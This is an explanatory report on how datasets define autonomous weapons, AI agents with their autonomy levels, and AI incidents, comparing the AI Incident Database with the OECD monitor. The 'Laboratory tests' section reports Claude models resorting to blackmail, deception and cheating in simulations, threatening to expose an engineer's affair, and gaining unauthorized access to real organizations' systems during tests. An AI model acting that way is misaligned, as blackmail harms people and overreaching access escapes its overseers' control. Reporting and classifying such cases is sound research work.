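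Lundgren and Wood point out that a system built only to destroy missiles can still kill people when the debris falls on a town. It isn't obvious whether such deaths meet the loss-of-life criterion in paragraph 25, so a codebook that uses the text needs its own rule. Counting deaths from falling debris would bring in nearly every air defense system, while counting only deaths at the target would leave out interceptors that can hit only incoming rockets.

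States agreed on the wording of the characterization but not on how it should be used. Turkey stated for the record that it regards the characterization as descriptive and opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. At a later preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, while Austria called for negotiations on a protocol and regretted that a few delegations had forced late changes. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", is a reasonable question. The group recommended that the existing treaty's review conference in November 2026 endorse the text and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

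### Four weapons under four definitions

The table below applies each definition to the same four weapons. The landmine is an ordinary one that explodes under pressure. The Patriot battery can run in an automatic mode, in which it fires at incoming threats unless the crew stops it. The loitering munition searches an area, finds a target of a preset type by itself, and attacks it. A pilot flies the drone and chooses its target, and software then steers it through the last seconds of the attack.

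| Weapon | US Defense Department | Red Cross | Former British | UN expert group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Patriot battery | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loitering munition | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Piloted drone with terminal guidance | No | No | No | No |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 or 3 |

The landmine is the hardest to code. Lundgren and Wood count landmines under the standard view, since a mine attacks without further human input. But arguably a mine doesn't select anyone, because whoever steps on it sets it off. The UN text also requires the system to identify a target, and it is a stretch to call a pressure plate's reaction to weight identification. More facts about mines won't settle this, so the codebook has to define "identify" and "select".

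The Patriot battery qualifies under the American definition because it can fire without further input, even if its crew usually keeps it in another mode. It meets the UN text because some of the aircraft it can shoot down have people on board, whatever its main purpose is. If a dataset recorded deployments instead of weapon types, the Patriot could count as autonomous at one base and not at another. A record of a battery whose crew approved every shot would show that the weapon was used, but not that it was used autonomously.

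Whether a loitering munition counts as autonomous depends on the model. SIPRI separated loitering weapons that could engage targets autonomously from those that couldn't, and a model that waits for an operator to approve each target would get a "no" in every column. A news report that only calls a weapon a "loitering munition" therefore doesn't give enough information to code it.

The piloted drone fails all four tests because a person selects the target. A small software change could reverse three of those results. If the drone can lock onto a different vehicle by itself after losing its target behind a building, it selects a target without the pilot.

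The choice of definition also affects when, or whether, autonomous weapons appear in a dataset's timeline. Under the American definition, they have existed for decades, so a graph of new types would start long before the current debate about AI, while under the former British definition the graph would be empty. Readers assessing a claim that autonomous weapons are "spreading" or "don't exist yet" can learn more from the dataset's inclusion rule than from its number of records.

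### A modular definition

Lundgren and Wood argue that no single definition of an autonomous weapon will suit every purpose. They compare the problem to defining a yellow Labrador. A geneticist may need to know which genes determine its coat color, while a hunter needs to know that it fetches birds. Similarly, a treaty, a training manual and a dataset may each need a different definition.

Lundgren and Wood's solution starts from a short base definition, to which users add the details they need. The base covers machine-based weapon systems that, once activated and if they work properly, can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input". "Machine-based" excludes animals and soldiers, who also select and attack targets by themselves. Lundgren and Wood mention American experiments in the Second World War with bats that carried incendiary devices. The condition about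 working properly keeps broken weapons in the category. Without it, a rule about weapons that "can" select targets might not apply to one whose sensor had failed.

They also want the base definition to be neutral about whether the weapons are legal, whether they exist yet, and what they are used for. The former British definition isn't neutral about whether the weapons exist, and a definition limited to weapons that attack people wouldn't be neutral about their use.

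The details come in ten groups. The four central ones cover the level of autonomy, the functions that are autonomous, whether the weapon is designed to be lethal, and whether it targets people or objects. The other six cover mobility, swarming, explosive or other physical force, electronic warfare, cyberattacks and information operations. Lundgren and Wood don't claim the list is complete.

For the functions, they suggest a US military model that splits an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This shows differences that a single label would hide. For example, they are much less troubled by a machine that tracks a target a human has already identified than by one that finds the target and then hands the tracking to a human.

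### Testing the modular approach

If the approach works for datasets, coders should be able to record the components once and let each user apply a definition afterward. Five components are enough for the four definitions above. For every component except the ability to kill, a "yes" means that the weapon does the task without human input at that moment.

| Weapon | Identifies a target | Selects it | Engages it | Can kill | Understands intent |
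|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patriot battery, automatic mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loitering munition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Piloted drone with terminal guidance | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The American and Red Cross definitions require a "yes" for selecting and engaging. The UN text also requires identifying and the ability to kill, and the former British definition requires understanding of intent. Applying these rules to the components gives every answer in the earlier table. The components also show that the piloted drone has an autonomous function in the last seconds of its attack, which the earlier table omits.

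Recording each feature of a weapon in a separate field helps most when a definition changes. When the UN group moved loss of life into its main description, a builder who had recorded only whether each weapon met the December draft would have had to recheck every record, while one with a separate field for the ability to kill could have produced the new list in minutes. A user who rejects all four definitions and cares only about weapons that target people could also filter the data, if the builder had recorded target type.

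The UN text shows one limit of this approach. Lundgren and Wood reserve the word "lethal" for weapons designed to kill, because almost anything, even a household hammer, can be used to kill. The chair of the UN group took the opposite position, that design purpose doesn't matter. A dataset with a single field for lethality, filled in as Lundgren and Wood suggest, couldn't reproduce the UN list. It would need one field for what the designers intended and another for what the weapon can do.

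Their level of autonomy is also only a placeholder, "level n", for which users must supply a scale. If one coder uses a three-level scale and another a ten-level one, their records can't be compared. A dataset should either publish its own scale with examples or drop the field and rely on the separate functions.

Even "selects a target" may be too coarse. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) divides the legal duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which particular person or object is to be attacked. People and machines can share these parts in different ways. Sari concludes that operators can't fully meet the duty when they switch the weapon on, because it concerns the actual person or object the weapon attacks. Four fields for selection would be too many for most datasets, but the codebook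 could define "selects" by the last part and answer "yes" if the machine determines which individual target is hit. This would also give coders a clear rule for the loitering munition and the piloted drone.

The approach takes a lot of coding time. Coding all 381 systems in SIPRI's dataset using Lundgren and Wood's ten groups, with six fields for the steps of an attack and one for each of the other groups, would mean filling in 15 fields per system, or 5,715 values. If we assume each value takes five minutes to find and enter, one coder would need about 476 hours, compared with 32 hours for a single yes-or-no answer per system. Having a second coder repeat the work to test reliability would double both figures. The real time per value would vary a great deal, because a weapon's mobility is usually obvious from a photograph, unlike its method of selecting targets.

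Most of that work is unnecessary for any one purpose. Coding the five components in the table would take about 159 hours on the same assumption, and a builder who doesn't need the former British definition can drop one of them. It makes sense to code the critical functions for every weapon and leave features such as swarming until a user needs them. It is also worth recording other features that coders will see while reading the sources for the critical functions, such as whether the weapon attacks people or objects. This takes little extra time, whereas adding them later means reopening the sources for all 381 systems.

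Dataset builders must also decide whether a weapon with several modes, such as the Patriot battery, gets one record or one for each mode. A single record should describe the most autonomous mode for which there is evidence, and a note should name that mode. Separate records are more precise, but a user who counts rows will count the same battery two or three times.

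## Deciding which AI agents to list and how autonomous they are

Companies sell hundreds of products as AI agents, but there is no agreed definition for deciding which ones qualify. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* takes properties that several existing definitions share and turns them into tests that a coder can apply to a product, rather than proposing a new definition.

### The ten tests

To be included in the index, a product must pass all four agency tests, at least one impact test and all three practicality tests. The researchers judged each product as it stood on December 31, 2025.

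| Group | Test | What the product needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (all required) | Autonomy | At least Level 2 of 5, where user and agent share the planning and the work |
| Agency | Goal complexity | Accepts a high-level task and reliably makes at least three tool calls by itself |
| Agency | Environmental interaction | Write access to a computer and a choice of tools |
| Agency | Generality | Handles vague instructions and adapts to related new tasks |
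| Impact (any one) | Public interest | 10,000 Google searches, or 20,000 GitHub stars for an open-source project |
| Impact | Market significance | A developer worth at least $1 billion |
| Impact | Developer significance | A developer that belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, appears in a 2024 transparency index, or signed one of two sets of safety commitments |
| Practicality (all required) | Public availability | Open to the public, not an internal tool or limited preview |
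| Practicality | Deployability | Works with minimal setup and no software engineering |
| Practicality | General purpose | Can do general tasks, however the developer advertises it |

A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as opening a file or running a search. GitHub is a website where programmers share code and give stars to projects they like.

The thresholds make vague ideas checkable. Coders may disagree about whether an agent "pursues complex goals", but they can count whether it made at least three tool calls. However, a minimum of three excludes few coding agents, since *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 45.6 tool calls per session among those on GitHub. An agent could also meet the minimum by opening three files in a row without planning anything.

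The impact tests measure different things, including public curiosity (searches) and company size (valuation). An agent only has to pass one test, so a little-used agent from a $1 billion company qualifies, but a start-up's agent may need 10,000 searches. Searches are also hard to count when a product's name has other meanings. "Comet" is both Perplexity's browser and an object in space, so the researchers used a language model to generate clearer terms, such as "perplexity comet". The rule doesn't specify a period for the 10,000 searches, although the record for Claude Code gives a monthly peak of 348,625.

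An agent's intended use doesn't matter under the general-purpose test, just as a weapon's design purpose doesn't matter under the UN chair's reading of "is capable of". Anthropic advertises Claude Code as a coding agent, but it qualifies because it can do other tasks by writing and running code. The researchers excluded GitHub Copilot as a coding-only agent. This distinction is hard to make because many coding agents can run any command on a computer.

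### From 95 candidates to 30 records

The researchers found 95 candidates by querying the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one prompt, they asked for "the most significant AI agents currently available". In another, they asked for products that many people use or talk about, or that come from notable companies. They also consulted two experts on Chinese AI and checked the candidates against three other lists. They coded ambiguous cases in full before deciding whether to keep them.

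These prompts favored famous products, and so did the impact tests that followed. A little-known agent that met every test could be missing because it appeared in no model's answers. The researchers published their prompts and accept corrections through a form, which helps, but rerunning the prompts with newer models will produce different candidates.

The published list of candidates gives no reasons for the rejections. A reader can guess why Harvey, an agent for lawyers, is missing, but will find it harder to tell which test Amazon's Nova Act failed. A column naming the failed test for each rejected agent would have made this clear.

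The final 30 agents consist of 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise agents, which automate work inside businesses. If a company sold both a ready-made agent and a tool for building agents, and the two had similar uses, the researchers combined them into one record. Products for different audiences got separate records. On the AI Agent Index website, OpenAI has five records, Google three and Anthropic two, together a third of the list.

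The way the agents were chosen affects one of the main findings, that nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The companies that make those models account for ten of the records, and the developer-significance test favors such companies. The finding may well hold for the whole market, but a list chosen this way can't establish that.

The category assignments are also somewhat uncertain. The website lists Browser Use, which automates web browsing, as an enterprise agent, but the paper uses it as an example of a browser agent. The index has only five browser agents, so moving one product changes that category's percentages a lot.

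### What the rule leaves out

The index excludes agents that companies use only internally, because they aren't publicly available. It therefore can't show what the most advanced agents can do, since AI companies may run these internally before selling them, or never sell them. The researchers describe agents inside leading AI companies as much more opaque than the ones they listed.

Frameworks that require programming fail the deployability test, which is presumably why CrewAI and OpenAI's Agent SDK were among the 95 candidates but not on the final list. Products with published code can still qualify, and 7 of the 30 listed have an open-source framework. But if a hospital builds its own agent from an open framework, neither the framework nor the hospital's agent will be listed.

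Broader lists include more of these products. AIAgentsList.com has over 600 products that it calls agentic. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) reviewed the marketed uses of 102 commercial agents and sorted them into orchestration, creation and insight. They then asked 31 people to try typical tasks with two of the agents, Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed but had significant trouble using the agents, partly because the agents' abilities didn't match what they expected. A list based on marketing is therefore better evidence of what companies promise than of what customers can do with the products.

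*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) is a security study designed to compare the protections built into coding agents. It required open-source projects to have at least 1,000 stars, one-twentieth of the index's threshold, but excluded general agents, which the index is meant to cover. Closed-source products needed enough official documentation for the researchers to assess their security. The researchers collected 75 records from code repositories, vendors and security disclosures, merged duplicates to get 56 candidates, and kept 40.

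Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are the only products on both lists. Zhu and colleagues give star counts for 25 products. Twelve of these have fewer than 20,000 stars, so they could enter the index only through searches or their developer's size.

The lists also classify one shared product differently. The index codes Claude Code as closed source, but Zhu and colleagues group it with open-source products because they studied an unofficial copy of its code recovered from a published software package. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but someone who merged the two datasets without reading both codebooks would get contradictory entries and might not notice.

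### Five levels of autonomy

The index's autonomy scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. The paper names each level after the user's role and illustrates the scale with a hypothetical agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. The user always makes the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

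| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user runs the project; the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports on demand |
| L2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide the tasks; the user can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks for advice; the user can comment or pause it but can't take over |
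| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential step |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can only watch and switch it off |

An agent's autonomy level measures how independently it runs, not how capable it is. Software that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has a higher level than a highly capable research agent that checks with its user before every step.

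A record should name the scale as well as the level, because different scales use the same words differently. On one scale reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the AI is a consultant at Level 2 and a collaborator at Level 3. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is a collaborator at Level 2 and a consultant at Level 3.

Feng and colleagues also propose a way to test an agent's level. An evaluator first gives the agent a set of tasks to do without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If not, the evaluator repeats the tasks with more and more user involvement until the agent succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level.

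This test doesn't quite match their definition. If a company replaced the agent's model with a better one, the agent might need less help and get a higher level, even though its designers had made no new decision about the user's role. Harder tasks would have the opposite effect. The level therefore reflects both design and ability, so a dataset that uses the test should also record the tasks and the success rate.

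*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* instead scores the code that runs an agent, which avoids the cost and risk of running the agent itself. Feng and colleagues object that code alone doesn't show how the agent and its user interact. Scoring code would also be impractical for most of the index, because 23 of the 30 products are fully closed source. The index's annotators ran no experiments, but they explored the products' own interfaces where possible.

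### Default, maximum or range

HubSpot, a business software company, sells an agent builder called Breeze. Users fill in templates to create an agent that, for example, responds to changes in a customer database. The index codes Breeze as L1 to L3 while the user designs the agent and L5 once the user deploys it.

The L5 code describes only some deployed agents. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, which is closer to L4, but its customers can also set up automatic triggers that run without approval. The scale also leaves the user undefined when a database change starts the agent, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and in this case nobody makes one. A codebook has to define the "user" as the employee who built the agent, the one responsible for it now, or the customer whose data it changes.

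The index's coders assessed the most capable version that a customer could readily configure, and noted the defaults. For many products they gave a range of levels. The choice between the ends of the range changes how products compare:

| Agent | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | L1 | L4 |
| ChatGPT Agent | L2 | L4 |
| Perplexity Comet | L4 | L5 |
| HubSpot Breeze | L1 | L5 |

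Breeze ties with Comet if agents are ranked by their highest autonomy level, and with Claude Code if they are ranked by their lowest. An average would put Breeze at L3, which describes neither the design stage nor an unattended agent. Summaries by category lose even more detail. The website lists chat agents as L1 to L3, but the individual records for Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, which it classes as chat agents, go up to L4.

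The maximum autonomy level is most useful to a regulator who wants to know what a product could do without supervision. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. But a maximum can exaggerate trends. If ten companies each add an optional unattended mode, the average maximum will rise even if no customer turns it on.

An agent's default autonomy level is better for studying what a new customer gets. A range is more complete than the default or the maximum alone, but it doesn't show which levels people use. It makes sense to record the default and the maximum in separate fields, each with the settings that produce it. For agent builders like Breeze, the design stage should also have its own field, because setting up an agent and running it are different activities.

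### What usage logs add

A list of agents, like a catalogue of weapons, doesn't show how much each one is used. Each product in the index counts once, whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. Logs from the companies that run agents can provide some of this missing information.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents. It describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment that depends on the model, the user and the product together, not as a fixed property of a system.

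By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. A user who lets the agent act without approval but watches closely and interrupts it doesn't fit neatly into any of the five levels.

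The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic highlighted the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat. This figure gives some information about the most ambitious uses but very little about ordinary ones. Duration is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

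Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from the programming interface and had Claude classify them. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is best read as an upper limit, since manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Sampling by tool call also gives extra weight to long jobs, because a programming task with 200 file edits has 200 chances to enter the sample, compared with one for an agent that sends a single email. Anthropic couldn't distinguish real use from tests, which probably account for several of the riskiest-looking groups of actions.

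A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026. Both Claude Code samples contain only interactive sessions, so they don't measure how common unattended agents are.

The line between chatbots and agents depends on how people use them. Using OpenAI's logs, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that 60.3% of turns in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, used at least one tool in a week of June 2026, compared with 21.9% in ChatGPT. Counting all Codex use as agentic would therefore include many plain conversations, while leaving out ChatGPT would miss a lot of tool use, because ChatGPT has far more users than Codex.

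The choice of measure matters just as much. Fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but Codex produced 16.5% of the text and code those accounts generated in the two products, measured in tokens. Among OpenAI staff, that share was 99.8%. Johnston and colleagues warn that these employees are not typical, because they know the models well and have no usage limits.

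Both companies studied their own products and published only summaries, so outsiders can't recheck the classifications. Richards and colleagues published the largest set of agent logs that anyone can download. It covers 635,886 sessions from 40,565 public projects on GitHub, with the prompts, tool calls and results, and includes sessions that failed. It leaves out private projects and agents that people run on their own computers, and 98.8% of the sessions came from GitHub's Copilot, which the AI Agent Index excludes.

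Trends in these logs can also mislead. Sessions surged in late November and early December 2025, but 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions in that period were requests for code review, which GitHub seems to have recorded as agent sessions only briefly. Apart from that surge, use peaked at about 3,000 sessions a day in early April 2026 and fell to about 840 by September. Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June, so the decline in GitHub sessions may reflect developers moving to other products rather than a general decline in agent use.

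### Counting the tools that agents can use

Governments rarely have access to company logs. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes a method that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed using public data. Many agents connect to outside services through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Developers publish small programs called servers, each of which gives agents one or more tools for tasks such as reading a calendar or sending a payment.

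Stein found 73,338 possible servers on GitHub and Smithery, a public registry. Removing duplicates, servers without stars, and entries that a language model classified as not real servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The model then sorted the tools into those that read data, those that help an agent reason, and "action" tools that change something outside the agent. Human reviewers agreed with 81% of these classifications.

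Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They made up only 36% of published tools, so counting tools would have understated their popularity. The data also provided early evidence of a change that interests financial regulators: the number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads are a rough stand-in for use. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool for reading files and nine for changing them, each installation counts as nine uses of tools that change files, even if the agent only reads. The figures also leave out private tools, servers that run remotely, and the ready-made connections inside chatbots.

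The figures also don't measure autonomy. Stein says autonomy depends on how someone configures an agent, not on its tools. For example, an agent with a payment tool may ask its user to approve every transfer. The growth in action tools shows that agents can do more, but not that people supervise them less. Stein also expects the method to stop working if agents start making their own tools, because those tools might never appear in a public registry.

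## Deciding what counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is over by the time anyone records it, so a coder can't look at it again later, as they could with a weapon or an agent. The remaining evidence is mostly news coverage, which mixes fatal crashes with lawsuits, laboratory tests and warnings about the future. The AI Incident Database's editors sort these stories by hand using a written guide, while the OECD leaves most of the sorting to language models. Their rules differ enough that they can list different events from the same day's news.

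### The five questions

Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions in the current guide, dated October 1, 2026. Editors count a story as an incident only if it passes all five.

| Question | What the editor needs | A story that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | One occurrence, or a series that an editor can trace | An article warning that deepfakes make online dating riskier |
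| Can the editor identify an AI system? | Evidence that AI was involved, even if nobody knows which model | A company calls an ordinary program "AI" |
| Did the AI help cause the harm? | A meaningful role in the chain of events | An electrical fault burns down an AI company's office |
| Was there harm or near harm? | An affected party and more than ordinary inconvenience | Thousands of people can't reach a chatbot for an hour |
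| Is the evidence adequate? | At least one source that supports the main facts | An unreliable detector flags a video as AI-generated, and nothing else supports this |

The evidence test is fairly lenient. The database records public allegations, and its editors don't rule on whether they are true, so titles often contain words like "reportedly". If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify or remove the record.

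For the third question, editors use a "but-for" test: would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without the AI? Suppose a thief phones a man in his daughter's cloned voice and asks for money. The man probably wouldn't have paid a stranger, so the event passes the test. If the thief had only used a chatbot to fix the spelling in a fake invoice, the victim might well have paid anyway, and the event would fail. The AI doesn't have to be the main cause, and nobody has to prove it was defective.

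The but-for test depends on what would have happened without the AI system, so the answer is sometimes a guess. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports of Israeli security forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors held these back until there was a known case of the system misidentifying a Palestinian. They could have treated the surveillance itself as a violation of privacy, but the people running the checkpoints might have caused the same harm without the software, and the event would then fail the test.

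The threshold for harm is low. A court filing that a lawyer has to correct, an unjustified account suspension or brief damage to someone's reputation can qualify. Whether an error becomes an incident often depends on what people do with the AI's output. Filing a legal citation that a chatbot invented is an incident, but there is normally none if the lawyer catches the citation in a private draft.

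### Reports, issues and variants

Each source document in the database is called a report. One incident can have several reports because lawsuits and apologies go into its existing record, as does the regulator's notice in the guide's robotaxi example.

An issue is a risk that hasn't yet led to a known harm. McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed this category because stories that didn't qualify as incidents were piling up in the review queue. The examples in their blog post include a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that could supposedly press charges with 97% accuracy, and research showing that small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software. Both stories describe a possible harm without identifying anyone who has been hurt.

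A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and harms. At the checkpoints, each further misidentification would be a variant of the first. McGregor and colleagues introduced variants because processing every such event by hand would soon overwhelm editors. They also proposed numbering variants after the incident they belong to, so that "AIID:100.3" would mean variant 3 of incident 100.

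Grouping similar events as variants of one incident saves work but makes the count of incidents harder to interpret. If one system misidentifies 100 people, the database could show one incident with 99 variants. Editors may also list repeated events as separate incidents when grouping them would hide different places, actors or official responses. The number of incidents therefore depends partly on what editors think users will want to look up.

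### A robot, an ambulance and a scam

Near harm means an AI system helped start a chain of events that could easily have caused harm, but something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, editors record an incident. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually don't, because a built-in safeguard contained the problem. The robot may have moved the same way both times, so an engineer studying the fault would want records of both events but find only one.

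The rule is less clear about people whose job is to intervene. Atherton and McGregor require the intervention to be independent of the system, but their definition of an AI system can include its human operators. A safety driver who brakes to stop a self-driving car from hitting a cyclist could therefore count as an outside rescuer or as part of the system. Dataset builders should settle this in their codebook before they start classifying incidents.

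A case from Austin, Texas, tests the rule that several reports make one incident. On March 1, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi there blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Waymo and emergency officials confirmed that a bystander's video showed this, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1543* (2026) has four reports on the case. One covers a later city meeting where officials said that up to five Waymos had blocked first responders. An editor could have created up to five incidents, one per car, but the database has a single record for the whole episode.

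The ambulance service said the delay had no significant effect on patient care. The case still qualifies as an incident because, under the guide, interference with an emergency response is normally serious enough. However, the page lists patients as allegedly harmed by the system, presumably because the database uses one field for both harmed and nearly harmed parties. Anyone counting injured patients from that field would get the wrong number.

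A scam with many victims could count as one incident or several. The same general scam template can also work across borders, often with a person or institution that local victims know (AI Incident Database, 2026). Suppose a gang clones a minister's voice and phones 300 pensioners, and one victim's case goes to court. Atherton and McGregor let editors record the campaign as one incident and add a second for the court case, if it is well documented and useful to find separately. They tell editors not to create a record for every target.

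The database would then have two incidents for 300 targets, and the pensioner would be in both. Under the guide, editors should link such records as "related incidents", but they also use that label for separate events that share only an actor or a method. A "part of" field would let users remove the overlap before counting.

### Laboratory tests

Anthropic researchers found that the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could resort to blackmail, deception and cheating in high-pressure simulations. The OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) classes this as a hazard, since no real-world harm occurred. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, it would be an issue at most, because misbehavior that stays inside a test normally can't be an incident. The AI Incident Database archives documents that support issues as well as incidents, so the presence of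 HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025) doesn't necessarily mean that the test it describes counts as an incident. In that earlier test, Claude Opus 4 often threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair.

This exclusion is one reason a record of harm can't also serve as a record of capability. If a new model learned in a laboratory to break into banks, the number of incidents wouldn't change until the model affected a real bank. The number can also rise without any technical progress, for example when scammers in another country start using a years-old voice-cloning tool.

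The exclusion no longer applies once a test affects outsiders. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that between April and July 2026, Claude models in misconfigured cybersecurity tests gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The breaches caused harm outside the laboratory, even though nobody intended an attack.

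### How the OECD defines and finds incidents

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definition of an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Psychological harm, financial loss and reputational damage all count.

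Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards because they could plausibly have led to such harm. The near miss in which a worker switches off a robot is therefore a hazard for the OECD and an incident for the AI Incident Database. Paeth and colleagues planned to align the database's "issue" category with the OECD's "hazard" category, but the database's 2026 guide still has the "issue" category and counts near harm as an incident.

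The OECD's definition of an incident also covers more causes, because it has no but-for test and includes harm from developing a system as well as from using it. For example, training a model on protected works could be an incident before anyone has used the model.

The OECD's methodology page explains how software applies these definitions. The news platform Event Registry first groups articles about the same event. About 1,000 events a day have AI-related tags. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one uses a summary of each remaining event to classify it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.

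The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. If the software first labels an event an incident but the models classify two of its three articles as hazards, the event's label changes to hazard. The label can therefore depend on whether journalists wrote more about what happened or about what might have happened.

Finally, the software compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and uses a model to determine whether to merge them. The OECD's page gives the output as around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another, which works out to about 3,650 or 10,950 records a year.

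The page also lists only three categories, but the explanation for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 record mentions a fourth, "complementary information". Without a published definition of that category, outsiders can't tell which stories the software left out because of it.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". This happened after a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance in Austin. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Impedes Emergency Response and Is Shot at During Austin Shootings* (2026), dated March 2, covers the obstruction. Eight weeks later, city officials' call for a safety meeting led to another record of the same obstruction, the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026).

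The software can also combine largely unrelated events. The March 2 record includes a separate episode in which someone shot at another Waymo. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Malfunctions Cause Traffic Disruptions and Emergency Response Interventions* (2026) groups cars that got stuck during emergencies in California with cars that blocked intersections in Nashville. Splitting one event raises the total and merging several lowers it, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

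### Five news items under both sets of rules

The five news items below are invented. The OECD column follows its written definitions and its warning about late articles.

| News item | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A warehouse robot swings its arm at workers until one of them cuts the power | Incident | Hazard |
| 2. Researchers report that a model tried blackmail in a simulated office | Issue | Hazard |
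| 3. A driverless taxi dents a parked car | Incident | Incident |
| 4. Six weeks later, a regulator investigates the dented car | Another report on item 3 | Probably a second incident |
| 5. Photos that a company collected to train an AI leak through an ordinary, badly protected file server | Outside its scope | Arguably an incident |

The AI Incident Database's definitions give two incidents and one issue, and the OECD's give three incidents and two hazards. Only the dented car is an incident under both, even though the incident totals differ by just one.

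Item 1 changes category because the two organizations treat near misses differently. Item 4 gets its own OECD record because it appears after the four-day window. Item 5 fails the but-for test, since the AI did nothing to cause the leak. But collecting photos is part of developing an AI system, and under the OECD's definition, this development may have led indirectly to a violation of privacy.

Adding issues and hazards to the incidents gives three records for the AI Incident Database and five for the OECD. The difference comes entirely from items 4 and 5, which are also the least certain entries, because the OECD's software might match item 4 to the original collision or classify item 5 as unrelated. Someone comparing the two datasets should therefore combine the categories and merge follow-up stories before looking for differences in coverage.

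### Ambiguities in more than 750 incidents

Paeth and colleagues reviewed the database when it had just over 750 incidents, looking for cases that were hard to fit to its rules. They sorted the problems into four overlapping themes: time, repetition, harm to society and missing facts.

A Dutch scandal over childcare benefits shows why incidents can be hard to date and count. Officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, and debatable whether this was one incident or one for each family. Under the 2026 guide, editors date an ongoing episode from its first documented harm, and use a lawsuit's date only if they can't establish an earlier one.

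Repetition is a problem because popular systems can fail many people in the same way. A translation program with a gender bias may repeat it for every user, and a chatbot that rarely makes things up can still mislead thousands. Paeth and colleagues suggest recording these cases as variants. They also suggest specialized databases, such as one that covers only political deepfakes, where specialists can record details that a general editor would miss.

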